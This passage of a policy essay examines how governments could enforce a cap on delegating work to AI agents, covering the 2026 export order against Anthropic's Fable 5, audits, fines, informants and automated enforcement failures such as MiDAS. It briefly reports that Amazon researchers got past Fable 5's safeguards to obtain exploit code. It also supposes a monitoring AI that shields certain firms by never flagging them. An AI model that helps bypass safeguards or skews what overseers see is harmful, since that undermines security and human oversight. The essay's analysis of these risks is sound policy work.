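Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which binds a single company immediately and without public consultation. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

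It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that export law best fits a model's weights, the numbers that let someone run their own copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a request. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

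The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown officials how to get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

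Anthropic later reported that the partner was Amazon, and that researchers there had got the model to write code exploiting one of the flaws. Anthropic repeated the test on eight other models, some older and much weaker, and all of them could do the same. That is fairly strong evidence that the flaw added little danger, although Anthropic ran the test itself. The government published neither its order nor its evidence. Relations were already bad, because the government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out one company.

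Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, though Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that the company agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. No statute required government approval for a new model, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

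Commerce had needed only one letter, and no inspectors, to get a product withdrawn worldwide. But Anthropic had no records of who its customers were, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. The order also did little to reduce delegation, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products remained available. A cap on delegation would have to bind all the main providers at once.

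### Filters that refuse some uses

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. An older model answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and the new one interrupts ordinary programming more often than its predecessor. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

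A filter for forbidden delegation would be harder to build. A request to break into a server looks suspicious in itself, but an order for 4,000 bolts looks the same whether or not a manager has considered it. The filter would work better if it looked for actions on a specific list, such as payments above a set amount or rejections of job applicants. Even then, the customer's software would have to supply some evidence of human approval.

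### Identity checks and suspended accounts

By October 2026 Anthropic was asking some users to prove who they were. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the purposes as preventing abuse, enforcing the company's policies and complying with the law. These users must show a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, runs the checks.

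Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost access after uploading Russian passports. One was a paying subscriber who lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers its service. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. The user in Georgia received a letter saying that automated systems had detected many signs of a policy violation and that staff had confirmed them. The letter did not specify the violation. Another user appealed without success.

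Nobody outside Anthropic knows what caused the suspensions. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that the company has not confirmed that nationality played any part. The evidence consists of posts by people with a grievance, and some users with Chinese passports passed the same checks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), a policy in force since 12 November excludes people in unsupported regions and companies controlled from those regions. For individuals, the test is where they live, which a passport does not reliably show.

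Identity checks would help enforce a delegation cap mainly by stopping a banned firm from opening a new account under another name. They are more useful for companies than for individuals, because an inspector needs to know which company holds an account, not which employee set it up. An enforcer could avoid collecting millions of passport scans by checking only business customers and accounts that can spend money.

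### The November rule on remote computing

US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. In January 2026 the government began to close this gap for some chips it allowed into China. Among other conditions, the recipient must check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

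Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies worldwide and also covers chips whose use changes after they are sold. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

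Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to around 760 H100s. At full capacity, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days.

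Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" by data centres, foundries and chip exporters, including on indirect ownership. Due diligence suits a rule about businesses better than it suits the June order's nationality test, because company ownership changes less often than the people using an account and leaves more paperwork. Ownership can still be difficult to trace through shell companies. A supplier can't avoid responsibility by asking no questions, because US export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

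*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the rule narrows the government's earlier position on remote access without entirely overturning it. The rule regulates chips and the data centres that use them, but does not treat every use of an American model as an export.

To prevent evasion, the rule counts the combined computing power of data centres that share work over a network. It seems less able to stop a customer from renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, none of which would see the total. Only a regulator that collected all their customer lists could detect this.

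The threshold is also far too high for a delegation cap. The largest openly available models fit on 16 H100s, so 760 H100s could run about 47 copies, each serving many people at once. A company could automate much of its office work without coming near the limit. The rule is based mainly on who the customer is and how much computing it receives, but a cap would also have to depend on what the customer lets the machine decide.

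### What happened when banks had to watch their customers

Banks have had comparable duties for decades: they must identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published figures from 19 institutions that had spent about $2.4 billion and employed 14,000 people on this work the year before. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 625 led to follow-up.

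The banks had an interest in making these duties look wasteful, and investigators can search the government's database of reports without contacting a bank. In a 2020 study, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used the banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most reports may never start a case while the archive still helps investigators who already have a suspect. An archive of AI use would probably work the same way, and would hold far more private material.

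It is much less clear that the system reduces crime. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover. Recovered money is an incomplete measure of success because it leaves out the crimes the system deterred. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how many there are, so defenders of the system can't show that its benefits exceed its costs.

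Penalties also give banks a reason to report too much. The economist Előd Takáts modelled a bank that pays a fine if it fails to report a launderer but very little if it reports an innocent customer. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports even transactions that hardly look suspicious, and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A regulator of AI providers could charge a similar fee, or at least publish how often each provider's reports are wrong.

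The same incentive leads suppliers to drop innocent customers altogether. Suppose a customer brings a provider a profit *m*, the penalty for serving a violator is *F*, and the provider thinks the customer has a probability *p* of being one. Serving the customer costs more than it earns when

*p* × *F* > *m*

If the profit is $500 and the penalty is $1 million, the provider should refuse anyone with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a violator. Close to that threshold, it would turn away almost 2,000 innocent customers for each violator, because their combined profit would not cover one penalty. Investigating each customer more closely might cost more than the $500 profit.

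Something like this happened to firms that send migrants' earnings abroad. In 2013 the British bank Barclays moved to close many of these firms' accounts, including that of Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia. Barclays cited the risk of money laundering, but many Somali families depended on the transfers and had few alternatives. A small manufacturer that lost its AI provider could face similar trouble if its competitors kept theirs.

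Compliance costs may also reduce the number of providers. In the Government Accountability Office's sample, these costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. If AI companies faced the same pattern, the duties would drive out small providers. Enforcement would be easier because the government would have fewer companies to supervise, but customers would depend more on the providers that remained.

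### Why CFCs were easier to control

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, is probably the best example of controlling a very large number of users through a few producers. It restricted production and trade of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Hundreds of millions of people owned products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and the protocol largely left them alone. Production was highly concentrated, with the American company DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

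CFC producers also had an unusually good reason to cooperate, because they could develop and sell substitutes that did most of the same jobs, and a ban guaranteed a market for them. AI companies would not have that incentive under a cap on delegation, because the obvious substitute for an AI agent is a human employee, whom they don't supply. Some might sell tools that help people make decisions themselves, but probably at a lower profit.

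Scientists could also check compliance with the CFC ban by measuring the atmosphere, without relying on producers' honesty. In 2018 one team reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A second team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental organisation, had also found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using the chemical. China tightened enforcement, and global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

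Illegal production had continued for about five years before anyone noticed, even though the escaped gas entered an atmosphere that scientists were already measuring. Delegation leaves no such trace. An enforcer could compare providers' reported work with the capacity of known chips, but this would miss unregistered chips, and efficiency gains would make it less precise. The enforcer would probably have to rely on tip-offs instead.

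### Control of a hub

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states gain power from networks of this kind. Many networks grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can get information about everyone who passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also exclude people from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use either effect, the state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub.

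Their main example is Swift, a Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. Governments have used its network both to gather intelligence and to punish. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained Swift's data by subpoena to look for terrorist financing. In 2012 Swift disconnected Iranian banks after the EU imposed sanctions and the United States applied pressure.

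Another reason AI companies are hubs is that few others can afford to build the best models, but the June order still fits the theory closely. Commerce first used its power to exclude, then lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to provide information. Anthropic's commitments include early government access to some new models, prompt notice of significant misuse and advance copies of its threat reports. These may all be sensible precautions, but the company negotiated them while its best product was offline.

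A government may not need to use this power often. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could obstruct the sale. A company in that position has a reason to agree to requests that the law doesn't require it to accept. This makes a cap easier to enforce, but it also makes the enforcement harder for outsiders to examine, because an informal request may leave no public record.

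Relying heavily on a hub to enforce limits also encourages its users to leave. Foreign businesses that lost access to Fable 5 without warning now have a reason to keep a second supplier outside the United States, and their governments have a reason to fund one. Openly released models weaken enforcement further, because a firm that runs one on its own machines has no provider that can identify it or cut it off.

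## Auditing a few and penalising heavily

When no AI provider can report a violation, the enforcer has to send inspectors. No government could audit a million firms every year, but a government could audit a small number at random and fine violators heavily enough to deter the rest.

### How a large fine saves audits

This idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money elsewhere. Suppose a firm gains *g* a year from unsanctioned automation and pays a fine *F* if an audit catches it. If *p* is the audit probability, meaning the chance of an audit in a given year, then cheating earns the firm *g* − *pF* on average. A firm that cares only about average profit will comply when

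*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

If the parts manufacturer would save $2 million a year by exceeding the cap, and the fine is $50 million, the annual audit probability has to be at least 4% to deter it. At that rate a firm waits 25 years for an audit on average, by which time it has saved $50 million, the same amount as the fine. If the firm can pay only $10 million, the probability has to be at least 20%.

Audits can also miss violations, for example when an auditor believes a manager who falsely claims to have read every order. If an audit finds only a share *d* of the violations it looks for, the condition becomes *p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*, and the enforcer has to do more audits to compensate. The table shows the number of audits needed each year for a million firms that could each gain $2 million from a violation.

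| Most a firm can pay | If audits find every violation | If audits find half |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| $10 million | 200,000 | 400,000 |

Audits use staff and money, whereas a fine only moves money from the firm to the treasury. An enforcer can therefore double the fine, halve the number of audits, and keep the same deterrent at lower cost. In the simplest version of Becker's model, the cheapest policy is an enormous fine and an audit probability close to zero.

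Auditing the firms most likely to be violating the rules can reduce the fine needed to deter them. The hypothetical screening test described earlier, which catches 95% of violators, flagged 38,600 firms out of a million. Auditing them all would take slightly fewer visits than auditing 4% of firms at random, but a violator would face a 95% chance of an audit. Even if audits found only half of all violations, a fine of about $4.2 million would be enough to deter violations. Firms would gradually learn what gets them flagged, so the enforcer should keep auditing some firms at random.

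### Why enormous fines disappoint

A firm can't pay a fine larger than its assets, and the law may also cap the fine. European Union law limits fines for cartels (groups of firms that secretly fix prices) to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. Under a similar rule, a manufacturer with a turnover of $100 million would pay at most $10 million. Owners can also put a risky operation into a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt if it is fined. Governments could add penalties that don't depend on the firm's wealth, such as banning its directors from running companies or suspending its AI accounts.

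Rare, ruinous penalties are also unjust. Suppose that 2% of a million firms cheat, the enforcer audits 8% of firms, and auditors catch half of the cheating firms they visit. About 800 violators pay $50 million each, while 19,200 pay nothing. If auditors also wrongly find a violation at 1% of the compliant firms they visit, another 784 firms pay $50 million each for violations they did not commit. Becker recognised that society might count the unequal treatment of caught and uncaught offenders as a loss in itself, which weakens the case for rare, heavy penalties.

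Officials might not impose such penalties. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and that English courts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser crimes. Prosecutors kept bargaining after Congress raised the penalties for liquor offences in 1929. A regulator who had to bankrupt a town's largest employer over unread purchase orders would face great pressure to settle. If officials impose a $50 million fine only one time in five, it deters no better than a $10 million fine they always impose.

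Research on crime suggests that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in a 2013 review, which the US National Institute of Justice summarised in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). A literature review by NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

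Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews studies of imprisonment and policing. Offending in Florida hardly changed when young people turned 18 and became liable to much heavier sentences in adult courts. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. But in a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines. Nagin concludes that a penalty has to be severe enough to matter but need not be draconian. Studies of policing consistently find that more officers on the street reduce serious crime. In one randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime places cut crime calls to the police by 6 to 13%.

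How far this applies to companies is uncertain, since they can calculate risks more carefully than most burglars. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud rose much less, so business offences may depend less on visible policing. But a manager who expects to change jobs in three years may discount a distant fine, take the bonus for automating a department and leave a successor to deal with the audit. Frequent audits with moderate fines therefore seem better than rare audits with enormous ones, even though they cost more.

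### The inspection game

Becker's condition treats the audit probability as fixed, but inspectors also respond to incentives, which creates what game theorists call an inspection game. If every firm complied, audits would find nothing and the inspectorate would want to save money by not auditing. If it stopped auditing, firms would start to cheat.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set out a simple version. An audit costs the inspectorate *k*, and catching a violator is worth *r* to it, perhaps in budget or reputation. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice, because the other would exploit it. In equilibrium each side therefore acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options:

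share of firms that cheat = *k* / *r*

audit probability = *g* / *F*

The fine does not appear in the first equation. If an audit costs $50,000 and catching a violator is worth $500,000 to the inspectorate, 10% of firms cheat. If the government doubles the fine from $50 million to $100 million, the audit probability falls from 4% to 2%, and 10% of firms still cheat. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded more generally that heavier penalties can reduce enforcement and leave crime unchanged. A government that wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police instead. In this example, halving the cost of an audit would halve the share of firms that cheat. Paying inspectors more for each violator they catch would have a similar effect, but would also tempt them to invent violations.

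Tsebelis assumed that neither side could commit in advance. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that his result fails when the policy-maker moves first. In their version, as Franckx (2002) explains in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, the inspector announces a policy and sticks to it, even when abandoning it would later seem sensible. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, find that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspections.

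A law could require 45,000 audits a year, for example, with the firms chosen at random. The audit probability would be 4.5%, and a $50 million fine would cost a violator $2.25 million a year on average, more than the $2 million gain. Firms would comply, so auditors would find almost nothing, but the auditors would have to keep auditing. Legislators would wonder why they were paying for the audits. The programme therefore needs a protected budget that does not depend on how many violations the auditors find.

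People also behave less strategically than the theory assumes. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of the game in a laboratory, in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief five points, and the fine was six points in some rounds and 25 in others. The theory predicted that the higher fine would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Instead both fell, and thefts fell more than inspections. A laboratory experiment with small stakes is a poor guide to corporate behaviour, but the result is a reason not to give up on fines altogether.

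Fines should also rise with the size of the breach. In Franckx's model, where firms can comply to different degrees, fines influence which degrees of violation a firm chooses between. If a small breach of the cap brings the same fine as full automation, a firm that has decided to cheat may as well automate everything.

### Danish taxpayers and third-party records

Enforcing tax law is a closer parallel to enforcing a delegation cap than policing street crime is, because it concerns money and paperwork. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

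Kleven and colleagues found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the tax authority, and on 37% of the income that no third party reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, which implies that the other 5% accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) summarises the conclusion that low evasion in rich countries has more to do with third-party reporting than with moral reluctance to cheat.

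People who had been audited also reported more of their income the following year, apparently because they now thought detection more likely. The letters raised self-reported income too, and more so when they stated a higher audit probability. But they threatened a 50% or 100% chance of an audit, so they are weak evidence of how firms would respond to a 4% chance.

Under a delegation cap, each AI provider could file an annual statement on each customer, much as an employer reports wages. It could give the total number of actions the customer's agents took, the value of the payments they made, and how many of those payments a person approved. These totals would expose far less than a full archive of requests. They would not show whether the person who approved a payment had thought about it, so third-party reports would work better for a cap on what agents may do than for a duty on humans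 to use their judgement. Providers would also need to face penalties for false reports, since an accurate one could lose them a customer.

Audits could then concentrate on firms that run their own models, since these firms are like taxpayers whose income no third party reports. If 950,000 of a million firms used providers that reported reliably, a 20% audit rate for the remaining 50,000 would require 10,000 audits a year instead of 200,000. The enforcer would still have to audit some of the 950,000, because a firm could keep an account with a provider for show and do the forbidden work on its own machines.

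### Informants and firms that confess

Employees who report violations can raise the chance of detection at little cost to the enforcer. Suppose ten people at the manufacturer know about a violation, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, close to the 20% needed for a $10 million fine to deter the violation. If automation leaves only one person who knows, the chance falls to 2%. Rewards for reporting should therefore be open to former employees, including those the software replaced.

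The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. In 2025 the Justice Department began offering rewards of up to 30% of the fine for reporting cartels and similar offences. Some evidence suggests that rewards encourage reporting. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

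Rewards can also encourage false reports and suspicion among colleagues. An enforcer could limit this by paying only for confirmed violations above a minimum size, so that nobody profits from reporting minor ones such as a colleague's automated email. Informants also need protection. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law on advanced AI lets certain employees sue over retaliation, though that law covers the companies that develop AI, not the many firms that use it.

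Leniency gives violators a reason to confess. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has automatically granted immunity to the first cartel member that confesses before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found that the number of cartels the department discovered rose just after the change and then fell below its earlier level. This is what one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

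In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.9 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Leniency would be weaker against a firm that broke a delegation cap alone, because the firm would have no partner who might confess first. But many violators would have help from a software vendor or a consultant. If immunity went to whichever confessed first, a firm would have to trust its vendor to keep quiet, and the vendor would have to trust every customer it had helped. One confession by a vendor could expose hundreds of firms. The enforcer should refuse leniency once it has announced an audit, and make those who confess repay what they saved by cheating. Otherwise firms could cheat until an audit looked likely and then confess.

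### Auditors without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other".

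The accord is one page long and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). In Becker's model, this means *F* is zero, so no audit probability is high enough to deter anyone. A company might still fear for its reputation, but under the accord the audit reports go to the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The accord says it may make sense to turn its promises into law over time.

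Illinois has already passed such a law. From 1 January 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance and internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, adds that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

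Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The penalties are small enough that a company that gained $2 million from a first violation would still come out ahead after paying the maximum fine, even if it was certain to get caught. To deter a later violation with the same gain, the chance of a maximum fine would have to be at least 67%. Publication may matter more than the fines, since customers and investors can read the findings.

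The Illinois law covers catastrophic risks from a few developers, not delegation by ordinary firms, but a delegation cap could use the same kind of outside auditor. The main weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to report favourably. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. An enforcer of a delegation cap should probably assign and pay its auditors the same way.

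### Why fines do not work on states

None of this works well against a state that breaks the limit. A state can keep inspectors out, so it largely controls how likely it is to be audited. It may also want AI for military power, which no fine clearly outweighs. Above all, no international court can send officers to seize a government's money at home.

Fines on states can work when the state already depends on whoever collects them. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an order about the discipline of judges. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. Members of an AI agreement could create a similar dependence by depositing money in advance, which they would lose if they broke the rules, but a state that refused to join would have no deposit to lose.

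## Using AI systems as the monitors

Suppose a million firms each use AI agents that take 1,000 recorded actions every working day, such as comparing two quotes or sending an order. An inspector who spends 30 seconds on each record can read 960 in eight hours. Reading all billion daily records would take just over a million inspectors, about one per firm. Even a 1% sample would take over 10,000, several times the 2,836 enforcement staff that the Prohibition service had in 1930. The figure of 1,000 actions is a guess, but a force of that size could read everything only if the guess were hundreds of times too high.

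An enforcer would therefore turn to AI for monitoring. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, expect people to struggle most to supervise AI systems that decide far faster and generate far more data than anyone can follow. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that regulators of advanced AI will have to use AI tools to keep up.

| Task | What the AI would do | What a mistake could lead to |
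|---|---|---|
| Sorting logs | Set aside routine records | Nobody reads an important record |
| Flagging firms | Report that a manager approved 400 orders in two seconds each | An innocent firm has to open its files |
| Choosing audits | Rank firms by the likelihood of a violation | Some firms face constant audits and others none |
| Drafting penalties | Propose a fine and write the notice | An innocent firm pays, or has to fight the case |

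The shortage of human readers is a good reason to let AI sort the logs, but it does not justify letting AI impose the penalties, because people could still make the final decisions. The hypothetical screening test described earlier flagged 38,600 firms out of a million. If each flagged firm took an investigator five days, and investigators worked 220 days a year, the enforcer would need about 880 of them.

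### A limit on delegation that depends on delegation

An enforcer that used AI in this way would itself be delegating to AI. It would probably be one of the largest users of AI in the country, so the law would have to exempt it from the limit. Firms would then ask for the same exemption for software that checks their own compliance. Someone must also check that the enforcer's AI works properly, and if another AI does this, that one needs checking too. Tallinn and Ngo call this arrangement "recursive supervision" and describe it as promising but speculative.

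Using AI systems as monitors may defeat the purpose of the limit, depending on what the law lets them do. An AI that reads purchase orders and passes suspicious cases to an official replaces hardly anyone, because nobody has ever employed a million inspectors to read them. But an AI that decides who has broken the law replaces the official, in a part of the state that can take people's money and close their businesses. The exemption for monitoring systems should therefore cover reading and flagging, but not deciding who has broken the law.

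An AI that only flags cases still has some power, because officials mostly see what it shows them. If it never flagged firms owned by the governing party's donors, it would protect those firms without deciding any cases. This is another reason to choose some audits at random, by a method the AI does not control.

The state no longer needs human officials once a penalty can take effect without any official's agreement. Because people often approve a machine's output by reflex, an official needs more than the power to sign off on a penalty. The official also needs evidence from outside the system, time to assess it and the authority to stop the case. Caputo draws similar rules from administrative law, which governs the powers that legislatures give to expert agencies. These rules include delegating only for limited purposes, reserving some decisions for people, and demanding the true reasons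 for a decision instead of a plausible justification written afterwards.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan reached that point in 2013 with software much simpler than today's AI. Its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and applied fixed rules called logic trees. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply by email and 14 by post, and the system treated silence as intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

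MiDAS then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state seized tax refunds and then wages. One claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved house and said the questionnaires never reached her. Late one evening, MiDAS closed her case within seconds, and the state collected nearly $6,000 from her. She acknowledged misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake.

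Accounts of the scandal often give an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) traces that figure to an early review of only some of the 53,633 flagged cases. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives better figures, from a review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
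|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was apparently much better at finding overpayments than at judging intent, which it had no means of assessing. Software that enforced a duty to use human judgement would have a similar weakness.

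The error rate was about half as high when an investigator took part, but still far too high, and the computer may have referred a different kind of case to investigators. Staff who made fraud findings themselves used the same logic trees as the software, so they did not necessarily provide a second opinion. A consulting firm had recommended that examiners review the computer's proposed decisions, but that any examiner who disagreed get a manager's approval. It also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, although that hesitation may have been one of Michigan's better safeguards.

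Appeals corrected few of the mistakes. They resolved only 4,955 cases, and the review later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015. The following month, the US Department of Labor warned that an automated system is not allowed to make such findings. The agency's director replied that staff had found no such limit in the regulations, according to a later opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

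The state refunded more than $20.8 million after the review. A court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, after a wait of nearly nine years. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that some of those accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* reproduces an appeal ruling that two senior officials were immune from personal liability on the remaining claims, because the notices and appeal rights in those cases had not violated any clearly established law.

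### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover overpaid social security benefits. The public inquiry called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Information Age reports that the government removed people from the process to try to raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year.

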